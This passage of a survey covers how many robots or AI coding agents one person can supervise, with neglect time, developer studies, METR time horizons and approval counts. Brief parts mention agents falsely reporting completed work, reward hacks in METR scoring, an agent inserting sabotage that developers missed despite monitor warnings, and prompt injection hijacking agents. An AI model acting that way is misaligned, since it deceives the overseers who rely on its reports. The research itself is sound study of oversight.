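Olsen and Wood's tests of robots alone had overestimated neglect time because people often return to a robot before it needs them. Perkins and colleagues argue that neglect time mixes two quantities, which they measure separately: how long the robot can work without help (its self-sufficient time) and how long the person estimates that it can.

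In this model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound, called the potential fan-out, on how many robots a person can keep working. The number the person actually keeps working falls further below that bound as their estimate of the robot's ability becomes less accurate.

Misjudging how long robots can work alone, in either direction, can reduce the number of working robots. As a simplified example, suppose a robot can work alone for 20 minutes, each interaction takes 5 minutes, and robots keep working during interactions. The potential fan-out is 5. An operator who believes the robots last only 10 minutes will return to each one after 10 minutes, and has time for only three. All three work continuously, but the operator could have run two more.

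Suppose the operator has five robots and believes each can work alone for 30 minutes. Each robot gets 5 minutes of attention, works alone for 20, and then sits idle for 10 until the operator returns. On average, only about 3.6 of the five are working. Adding two robots would fill the operator's spare time and raise the average number working to 5, but each of the seven would still be idle for 10 minutes in every 35. The average can't exceed 5 whatever the operator believes, because that limit depends only on how long the robots can run alone and how long each interaction takes.

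The original formula overestimates fan-out in both cases. If an experimenter enters the 20 minutes that a robot can actually be left alone, the formula gives 5 for the cautious operator, who manages 3. If the experimenter enters the 30 minutes that the overconfident operator leaves each robot alone, it gives 7, more than any operator could manage with these robots. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out and that the new model was more accurate.

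### Measuring belief in an escape room

To measure neglect tolerance and interaction time separately, an experimenter has to know what the operator expects and what the robot could have done if left alone. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulations built for this kind of research. Both are versions of an escape room, a game in which players search for keys and clues to escape within a time limit. One person directs a team of robots that find keys and carry them to locks. The player could spend the whole game with a single robot, but would not finish in time.

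In the first version, the player works with one robot at a time and estimates how long it can work on its own. The player then returns to an overview that shows the paths the robots should be following and countdown timers based on the estimates. The overview doesn't show the robots' actual movements, so the player can't supervise them by watching the map. The robots travel in straight lines at a fixed speed, which lets the experimenters calculate self-sufficient time from the distance and the task.

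The second version is less predictable. It has walls, rooms with hidden contents, and other traffic that can block the way. Players can give a robot an ordered list of tasks, and robots can find a new route when blocked. In some trials the robots also send messages, for example to report that they have no task or cannot reach their destination.

When a player interrupts a robot in this version, the experimenters estimate how long it could have worked alone by adding the time it had already done so to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path without changing route. If a player returns after 10 seconds to a robot with 25 seconds of its path left, the estimate is 35 seconds, of which the player used 10. Perkins and colleagues note that this estimate may need correcting when heavy traffic often forces robots to change course.

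*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a study in a new test environment with uncertainty from the surroundings, the robots and the interactions. The new model was again more accurate than two earlier ones, and it kept its upper bound when the researchers corrected for measurement error. The earlier models had no upper bound. In the original formula, for example, predicted fan-out grows without limit as measured neglect time grows, even if that time is long only because the operator was slow to return.

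*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three successive experiments in which its new model predicted fan-out more accurately than earlier models. Perkins concludes that the number of robots a person can run depends on how well the person's use of attention matches what the robots can do, not on the robots' autonomy alone. This implies that a designer could improve a team without changing the robots, by helping the operator judge more accurately when to return to each one.

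The work also extended the model to commands sent to a group of robots, which the earlier formulas could not handle. Large teams needed group commands, but with them the operator became measurably less able to see what each robot was doing and redirect it individually as the team grew. A high fan-out under group control therefore doesn't mean the person is supervising each robot as closely as before.

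### How far the distinction goes

Perkins describes the human part of the model as an attentional strategy, which is broader than a belief about how long the robot can last without attention. This description fits the evidence better. In Crandall and Cummings's study, average neglect time was more than twice as long with teams of eight robots as with teams of two, and people are unlikely to have thought the robots were more than twice as capable just because there were more of them.

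Asking for an estimate, as in the escape room, can help distinguish distrust from other reasons for returning early, such as having nothing else to do.

The simulations also make self-sufficient time easier to measure than it would be elsewhere. Perkins and colleagues counted any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key scored the same as one carrying the right key. In a task where active robots can do harm, the upper bound would have to be based on how long they can act correctly, which may be much shorter than how long they can stay busy.

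An AI agent has no planned path whose remaining length an experimenter can measure. If a person interrupts it after 10 minutes, the experimenter knows only that it ran for 10 minutes, and the work may already have gone wrong. But if the experimenter can save the agent's state and working environment at the moment of the interruption, a copy can continue without the person, which isn't possible with a robot in a building. Checking the copy's work would then show whether the interruption prevented a failure or came long before the agent needed help.

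## Experiments with developers supervising several coding agents

Many developers now run several coding agents at once and switch between them. Like a robot operator, a developer has to choose which agent to return to, catch up on what it has done, plan the next step and give it instructions. The developer also has to check whether the finished work is right, which may mean reading hundreds of lines of unfamiliar code. A robot operator could usually see on a map whether the robot had reached its marker.

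### What interaction time consists of

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they worked. In Sheridan's older model of supervisory control, a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. The developers' diagrams suggested seven activities instead: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand, and updating the files that guide agents in later tasks.

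The developers distinguished waiting from monitoring. While waiting, they supervised other agents, did unrelated work or watched videos, so only waiting counts as neglect time. They also treated review as a separate stage that begins when the agent stops, whereas Sheridan included it in monitoring. They usually gave the agent their written plan as its first instruction, so part of the interaction time comes before the agent starts.

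Reviewing an agent's work can take longer than the agent took to produce it. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), three coding tools built the same applications, and a person inspected each result according to a fixed protocol. For a chat application, the tools ran for 8:12, 5:44 and 6:23 minutes, and the inspections took 11:37, 5:44 and 8:57. If the run counts as neglect time and the inspection as interaction time, the original formula gives fan-outs of 1.7, 2.0 and 1.7. Including the time to write instructions or request corrections would lower these figures. The protocol covered every layer of the code, so a less thorough reviewer could run more agents.

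Developers often have to review an agent's code more than once. Developers quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found agents' code slower to review than their own. After each fix, they felt they had to review all of it again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. If each review takes 9 minutes and the code needs two rounds of correction, the developer spends 27 minutes on three reviews, however quickly the agent makes the fixes.

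*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Fifty-nine percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. The figures were similar for tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58 percent) and for uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57 percent). While 83 percent said agents reduced their workload, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82 percent of participants reported spending less time writing code, and those who answered both rounds of the survey reported a shift toward verification.

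These surveys measure how demanding the work feels, not how many minutes it takes. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) cautions that a person may look at code for several reasons, so even a screen recording may not show how much time the work takes. Logs are also ambiguous, because a gap between messages can include reading, thinking or a lunch break. In *TraceLab* (2026), the median gap before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one gap in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes.

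### Noticing an agent and returning to it

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most of the group ran between two and four. They typically started another session because they were waiting for the first.

Ten of the 14 developers arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. Developers still missed signals, most consistently errors and agents' requests for clarification. An agent would ask a question and then sit idle until its developer happened to look. Cummings and Mitchell had timed such unnoticed waiting with simulated aircraft, but Long and colleagues did not time it in the interviews. Of the 16 developers they recruited for a later experiment, 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status.

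Returning to an agent also takes effort. By the time one interviewee got back to the first agent, they could no longer remember or find what they had told it. In the later group, 14 of 16 participants found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 15 had trouble reconstructing the agents' decisions.

Many unattended periods are too short to use well. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, logged 119 waits by 16 people who used agents to make videos or prototype web applications. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants spent 35 percent of their waiting time on other browser tabs, and ten were not quite happy with how they had used the waits. Some said they had to keep checking on the agent while doing something else. A formula that counts all time away from the agent as free time would therefore overstate how much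 they gained.

These users also couldn't predict how long a wait would last. Pu and colleagues tried having a language model predict it, but dropped the idea because the model was not accurate enough and tended to overestimate the wait.

The researchers also tested a side chat, shown beside the agent's own chat, that pointed out decisions the agent had made and answered questions about its work. The share of time participants spent on other tabs fell to 13 percent, and six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. But median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The side chat shortened the detection delay by getting participants to monitor the agent while they waited, so each agent took up more of their attention.

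Developers mostly step in because an agent is doing the wrong thing, not because it has stopped. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 51 percent when it changed more than they had requested, and 34 percent when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An agent can misunderstand a task without producing a visible error, so a developer may have to read some of its work to notice.

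How much developers leave to an agent depends heavily on the developer. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how independently they let agents work in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent. The respondents used various agents, so some of the difference between developers may reflect their tools. Even so, measurements of how long people leave agents alone would partly reflect differences between the people. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats supervisability as depending on both the operator and the system.

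### Raising fan-out without changing the agents

After the interviews, Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, an interface that runs alongside a developer's usual coding tools. Its planning view finds tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, then proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. A second component records and summarizes each session. A dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which appear to need help.

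The 16 developers, all from one company, each worked for 20 minutes with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes without it, on a different project each time. Half started with ParallelPilot. Each project was a small web application with six tickets (written requests for a feature or change). In both conditions, the agents were GitHub Copilot sessions with the same default model. Without ParallelPilot, participants could still ask Copilot for a plan, open several sessions and keep notes.

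| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

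All of these differences were statistically significant except the last two. An interface can therefore raise the number of agents a person keeps working, even with the same underlying model. In Olsen and Wood's earlier work with robots, a smaller screen reduced fan-out.

Throughput rose by 63 percent, while the peak number of agents rose by 41 percent, so the extra agents may not account for the whole gain. Participants reported less overlap between agents' work. One of the earlier interviewees had found that reconciling overlapping changes could take longer than doing the tasks one after another. Besides providing a dashboard, ParallelPilot wrote starting instructions for the agents and gave each one a separate copy of the project. The experiment tested these features together, so it can't show how much the dashboard contributed by itself.

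ParallelPilot did not clearly make it easier to check whether an agent's work was correct. Nine participants saw no difference in how easily they could verify output, four preferred ParallelPilot and three preferred working without it. The dashboard responds to long inactivity, errors, questions and completion messages, but an agent may fail silently without a long pause, an error or a question. The dashboard also lists an agent as finished based on the agent's own message, although it asks the developer to check the result. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 percent of developers said their agents often reported completion when parts of the work were missing or broken.

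Easier tracking may make later checks harder. Some participants said that reconstructing what each agent had done normally helped them remember it. They did this less with ParallelPilot, and one described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Another reported being less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect an agent's work deeply. These comments come from a few people after short sessions, but they suggest that a developer could save time noticing that an agent needs attention and then lose some of it correcting the agent.

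### What six short tickets could not test

Fourteen participants finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot, compared with eight without it. The experiment could not measure how many more agents those who finished early might have handled, the same task saturation problem that Olsen and Wood had with their mazes. The tickets also limited how much work could be done in parallel. In each project, two tickets changed the same file, two others had to be done in order because one depended on the other, and two were independent. A developer who did the tickets in each of the first two pairs one after the other could have at most four under way at once, and the average peak with ParallelPilot was already 3.25.

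Long and colleagues note that 20 minutes may be too short to show the full difficulty of recovering context, because developers can still remember what each agent was doing. Fifteen of the 16 developers rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. The effort ratings are their own judgments, made after each session.

The most important omission is code review, which participants did not have to do. They also did not have to merge the code into a shared project. The researchers checked that each ticket marked complete corresponded to an actual change in the code, but not that the change was correct. Throughput therefore measures how fast the teams produced changes, whether or not anyone had verified them.

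Suppose an agent runs for 8 minutes, and the developer then takes 2 minutes to notice it has stopped, catch up and give the next instruction. Fan-out is 5, and a dashboard that halves those 2 minutes raises it to 9. If the developer also spends 8 minutes reviewing the work each time, the same dashboard cuts interaction time only from 10 minutes to 9, and fan-out rises from 1.8 to about 1.9. When developers have to check the code, a tool that saves time on everything except review will do little to raise fan-out.

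Reading everything an agent writes would take even longer. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens, or short pieces of text, per second. They put adult reading speed at about 5.3 tokens per second, so a minute of continuous output would take six to nine minutes to read. Developers have to choose what to skip, so interaction time depends partly on how much risk they accept.

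### Passing supervision to other agents

Developers can also have other agents do some of the supervising. Park and colleagues studied this in 102 discussions posted on three Reddit forums between May and August 2026. They marked 1,114 passages about supervision in 30 of these discussions. Review accounted for 366 passages, more than any other activity, though the number of mentions doesn't measure the time spent on it.

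Review was also the activity that developers delegated most extensively to agents. Some used models from different companies to check each other, reasoning that each would miss different problems. Others ran separate reviews for security, gaps in the tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single reviewer looking for everything tended to give generic advice. One developer had a reviewing agent send faults back to the agent that wrote the code until it found no more. Others assigned agents to watch for stuck sessions.

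Whether this lowers interaction time depends on what the developer does afterwards. In the earlier example, two rounds of correction required three reviews and 27 minutes. If a reviewing agent finds both problems first, the developer can review only the final version, in 9 minutes, which saves 18 minutes and still includes reading all the code. A developer who accepts the reviewing agent's verdict without reading anything saves all 27 minutes but won't learn of mistakes that both agents missed. The results in *Built on Broken Assumptions* suggest that there would be some such mistakes.

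Setting up the arrangement also takes time, because developers have to decide in advance what the agents should watch for, how they should respond to problems and when the loop should stop. If setup takes an hour and saves 18 minutes on each task, the total time saved exceeds the setup time on the fourth task. Maintaining the instructions and dealing with false alarms would increase the number of tasks needed.

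*Coding with "Enemy"* (Ye, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which Long and colleagues cite, describes an experiment in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

Many developers in the Reddit discussions combined the two kinds of review. Agents handled obvious mistakes and departures from the plan, and the developer reviewed the rest. Some developers did certain work themselves because a small change took longer to explain than to make, or because they wanted to keep understanding the code. One periodically rewrote a risky function without an agent to maintain that understanding.

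Park and colleagues leave the effect of these practices on developers' time and errors to future research. They chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so the accounts probably come from people with unusually elaborate methods. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 12 percent of developers relied on another AI tool to review agents' code.

Delegated review can also lengthen an agent's neglect time without making the agent more capable. An agent that used to stop after 8 minutes might now run for half an hour, through several rounds of review and correction, before a person needs to check it.

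### Why these numbers differ from robot fan-outs

The numbers of coding agents measure different things from the robot fan-outs, though they look similar to some of them. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) adds another measure, the average number of main agents running while at least one session was active, for seven of METR's technical staff.

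| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Olsen and Wood, dense mazes | 1.5 to 5.1 | Average number of robots moving, with 18 available |
| Crandall and Cummings | 4 to 6 | Team sizes with the best scores |
| Long and colleagues, interviews | 3 | Sessions that 8 of 14 developers said they usually ran |
| Long and colleagues, experiment | 2.3 and 3.3 | Average peak without and with ParallelPilot |
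| METR | 1.05 to 1.52 for six people, 2.32 for one | Time-weighted average of main agents |

The peak number of agents a developer runs at once can be much higher than the average. A developer who runs three agents for five minutes of an hour and one for the rest has a peak of 3 and an average of about 1.2. Even peaks are usually low in ordinary use. In Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, 84 percent of Claude Code users peaked at one or two agents.

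In both robot experiments, the researchers decided how many robots each person had, but Long and colleagues let developers choose how many agents to start. Their result therefore also reflects the developers' caution and the number of tickets available. Crandall and Cummings also subtracted lost robots from the score, whereas a peak count of agents includes those writing unusable code.

A single session can produce very different figures. Suppose a developer starts three agents together, each runs for 10 minutes, and the developer then reviews their work one at a time, for 10 minutes each. The peak number of agents running at once is 3. The original fan-out formula gives 2, because neglect time and interaction time are both 10 minutes. The average number of agents running over the full 40 minutes, including review, is 0.75.

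## Benchmark measures of how little human help an agent needs

The experiments with developers measured people and agents together, so a low number could reflect a cautious developer as easily as a weak agent. In most benchmarks, an agent works on a task alone and receives a score at the end. This makes agents easier to compare, but few benchmarks record how much help an agent would have needed, which a supervisor also wants to know.

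### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the tasks still come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR measures how long the tasks take people by paying professionals to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of two and a half. When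 METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks of the task.

The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $k$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With $h$ at 4 hours and $k$ at 1, the agent has a 50 percent chance on a four-hour task, 80 percent on a one-hour task and 20 percent on a sixteen-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore one hour.

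An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50 percent horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on each one. In METR's example, an agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a supervisor gives an agent the same kind of work every day, the agent's record on that work is likely to be a better guide than its horizon.

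### The newest figures and how far to trust them

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

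The longest tasks have the least reliable human timings. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. By May it was warning that horizons above 16 hours measured with that suite were unreliable. The November suite has much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that their human times are mostly estimates.

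Even the shorter horizons are imprecise. In a note on the measure's limits, one of its main creators at METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. The trend is therefore better established than any one model's horizon, which a supervisor needs to decide when to return to an agent.

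The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, while difficulty rises steadily above that range. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

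Scoring decisions can matter more than any of this. METR's reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted flagged attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. A flagged attempt that passes the automatic check is a silent failure, so a supervisor who relied on that check would have greatly overestimated what the model could do alone.

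### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have answers that software can check. According to the METR note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. An agent with a four-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of only about 2.5 to 6 minutes on work that depends on seeing a screen. The type of work can change the result for the same agent, just as the density of trees in the field can for the same robot.

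Judgment is another weak point. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of them useful. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. An employer with a lower performance threshold might have accepted some of the same work.

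Companies' records of their own use support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google to estimate horizons at 80 percent success. According to Faisal, Naam's estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours.

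That comparison is loose, because Naam derived the METR figures from a general index of AI capability instead of direct measurements of the same models. If the two OpenAI figures describe similar work, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 80 percent at 15 minutes to nearly 50 percent at two to four hours. A supervisor who can accept failure about half the time could hand over tasks of two to four hours, while one who needs 80 percent success would have to keep to tasks of about 15 minutes.

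### Why a time horizon is not a neglect time

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, using human working time as the scale. METR says it does not measure how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a horizon, like a neglect time from the half-life model, has to be converted from human working time to the time the agent would actually run.

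The test also has no supervisor, and none of the tasks METR used up to January 2026 involved a back-and-forth with a person. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets a manager's usual feedback on a three-year project, or could do that person's job with no feedback at all. The tasks can't answer this because they include no feedback.

Suppose two agents each complete half of all four-hour tasks without help, so the benchmark gives them the same horizon. When the first agent fails, it has usually stopped with a question that a person could answer in a minute. The second usually submits wrong work and reports success. With a person available, the first agent might complete most of its tasks with a few minutes of help on each, while every result from the second would need careful checking. The horizon therefore understates what the first agent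 can do with a little help and doesn't measure how much checking the second needs.

The benchmark also scores every failure as zero, however much damage the agent did. According to the METR note, people can't delegate every task shorter than the 50 percent horizon, since some work is worth automating only above 98 percent reliability. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty.

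The same note argues that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. If a project goes from needing eight interventions of 10 minutes to four of 20 minutes, the total interaction time is still 80 minutes, although the person is interrupted less often, which may be worth something. To estimate the time saved, METR would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves, for example from screen recordings.

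### Counting the approvals an agent needs

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures autonomy by how often an agent needs a person's approval. The paper studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page to hijack an agent that reads it. Many agents guard against this by asking a person to confirm every consequential action, such as sending a message or running code.

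Information-flow control can make many of these requests unnecessary. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from untrusted data is untrusted too. Other labels record who may read the data. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy. It allows actions that comply without asking a person, and either blocks the rest or asks for approval.

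Let $v_i$ be the number of actions in the agent's run on task $i$ that don't comply with the policy. For $n$ tasks, human-in-the-loop load and the task completion rate with at most $k$ approvals are

$$\text{load} = \sum_{i\,\text{completed}} v_i, \qquad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tasks completed with } v_i \le k}{n}.$$

Here is an invented example with five tasks:

| Task | Completed? | Actions needing approval | Counted in the load |
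|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an invoice | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Summarize a web page | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Reply to an email | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Book a trip | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Reorganize a shared folder | No | 12 | not counted |

The load is 5. TCR@0 is 40 percent, because the agent completed two of the five tasks without any approvals. TCR@1 is 60 percent and TCR@4 is 80 percent. Allowing more than four approvals doesn't raise the rate, because the agent never completes the fifth task.

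Kolluri and colleagues leave failed tasks out of the load because a person would probably reject some of the agent's actions and stop the run. In most of the failed runs they saw, the agent kept trying actions that broke the policy and got nowhere. A person would still have spent time discovering this, so the load omits some of the most frustrating supervision. The load can also rise when an agent improves. If the agent in the example learned to complete the fifth task with its 12 approvals, its load would rise from 5 to 17, although it would now complete every task. TCR@k avoids this problem by dividing by all tasks.

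The researchers built an agent, Prudentia, that accounts for the policy when it plans. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Prudentia reduced the load by up to 1.9 times compared with Fides, an earlier agent with the same kind of protection, and its completion rate without approvals was up to 9 percent higher. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, its load was zero. Even basic information-flow control reduced the load on AgentDojo by up to 1.5 times without lowering the completion rate, so some of the gain came from the software around the model rather than from a more capable planner.

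Both measures count approvals rather than minutes. Prudentia can ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving each action that depends on it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, which would need ten approvals or one endorsement. If each approval takes 10 seconds and reading the email carefully takes 2 minutes, the endorsement takes 20 seconds longer than the ten approvals combined. It may still be better, because the person can leave afterwards instead of coming back ten times.

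The calculation also assumes that a person would approve every request in a completed task, and the researchers counted requests when no attack was under way. It therefore doesn't show whether people would notice a dangerous request among many harmless ones. The policy protects only against prompt injection. An agent that misunderstands its user can comply with the policy and still email the wrong file to someone with permission to read it. Removing an approval step that the policy makes unnecessary also removes a chance to catch such mistakes.

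### Logs of help in autonomous science

Researchers who build agents for laboratory work have started to publish how often people stepped in. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measures the electrical behavior of tiny devices at very low temperatures. In a blinded trial, the agent had to work out how layers of graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, were stacked in two devices. For both devices, its answer matched the one an expert had already measured and sealed.

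The operator intervened twice in one session and not in the other. The first intervention was a ruling on a leaking current, a safety problem that HERA had raised itself. In the second, the operator asked for a more detailed measurement after HERA had reached its conclusion. Under this broad rule, answering the agent counts the same as correcting it. Both sessions would score zero under a narrower rule that counted only unrequested corrections made before the conclusion.

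Under the broad rule, an agent can also appear to need less help by ignoring a problem. If HERA had ignored the leak and carried on, it would have needed one fewer intervention but might have damaged the device.

HERA waited 11.4 hours for that one ruling, and Gomez and colleagues exclude the wait from the session's active hours. This makes sense for measuring how long the agent worked, but the laboratory still lost the time. Under Cummings and Mitchell's formula, the delay would count as waiting time, which lowers the number of machines one person can run.

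Laboratory members also helped before the sessions began by assembling a collection of measurement protocols, analysis software and references for the agent. To test how much this mattered, Gomez and colleagues ran two models on one of the devices with only the software. One got the stacking wrong, and the other got it right but relied on claims that its measurements didn't support. These were the shortest sessions on that device, at about 4 active hours, compared with 13 and 14 for one of the models when it had the full collection. Finishing quickly was therefore a poor sign of whether the agent could be left alone. To prepare HERA for a different kind of experiment, an expert spent a few hours writing a new protocol, which then needed two corrections before the agent could work without help.

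*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes help that a later run would need again from help that it wouldn't. Its agent studied how the surface of a copper-zinc catalyst changes when other molecules attach to it, and went from the first proposal to a finished manuscript in about two weeks. The agent made 13,679 tool calls and received 16 human interventions. One was the initial specification, four were technical corrections, two changed the direction of the research, and nine were approvals or other decisions at points where the agent had to choose between paths.

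The researchers stored each technical correction as a reusable instruction, and none of the four problems came back. A second project with the same instructions might need 12 interventions instead of 16, if everything else went the same way. With only one run, nobody can tell how much the number of interventions would vary.

The choice of rule changes the apparent autonomy of this one run considerably:

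| What counts as an intervention | Number | Average interval over two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All human input | 16 | 21 hours |
| All except the initial specification | 15 | 22 hours |
| Also leaving out corrections stored for reuse | 11 | 31 hours |
| Only changes to the direction of the research | 2 | 7 days |

There were 15 interventions, counting every check-in in which someone changed, corrected, approved or stopped the work. The intervals between them aren't neglect times, because most of the interventions were approvals that the system requested at planned checkpoints, and the work could have gone wrong between them. The log also omits how long each intervention took and how often someone read the agent's progress and decided to do nothing, which also takes attention.

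A second agent, the auditor, did some of the supervision. It overturned the draft manuscript's main claim after noticing that two results differed in more than the factor the claim relied on, and it blocked a comparison that used inconsistent settings. The 16 interventions therefore measure how much human help the agent and its auditor needed together.

Experts working with the team estimated that an experienced researcher would need one to two months for a similar project, roughly two to four times as long as the agent took.

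### Rating autonomy by the user's role or by the code

In HERA, the operator chooses before each session whether measurements run as soon as the agent has written the code for them or wait for the operator to start them. The same agent can therefore need hundreds of approvals or none. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision of this kind, separate from the agent's capability. They define five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent asks. An approver is involved only when the agent needs permission or can't continue, and an observer watches and can stop the agent.

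In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent's orchestration code, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls when the model runs, without running the agent. They rate the code on impact (what the agent can affect) and oversight (how far people can follow and control it). For example, an inspector can see whether the code lets the agent run programs on the user's computer and whether it pauses for a person first. The researchers demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Inspecting the code saves money and avoids the risk of testing a dangerous agent.

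The two methods can give different answers about the same agent. Suppose the code pauses before every payment, but the user habitually clicks "approve" without reading. The user is formally an approver but in practice is closer to an inattentive observer. If the user instead reads everything and rewrites half of it, they work more like a collaborator, even though the code is the same. Code inspection shows what control is available, while a description of the user's role is accurate only if the user behaves as the designer intended.

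Neither rating measures how long the agent's work stays acceptable. A developer could connect a weak model to code that never pauses, and the resulting agent would rate as highly autonomous on both scales even though its work went wrong within a minute. These ratings are more useful for deciding what an agent may do than when to come back to it. A time horizon, in contrast, describes what the agent can do in a test but not what anyone has allowed it to do in use.

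### When the agent recognizes the test

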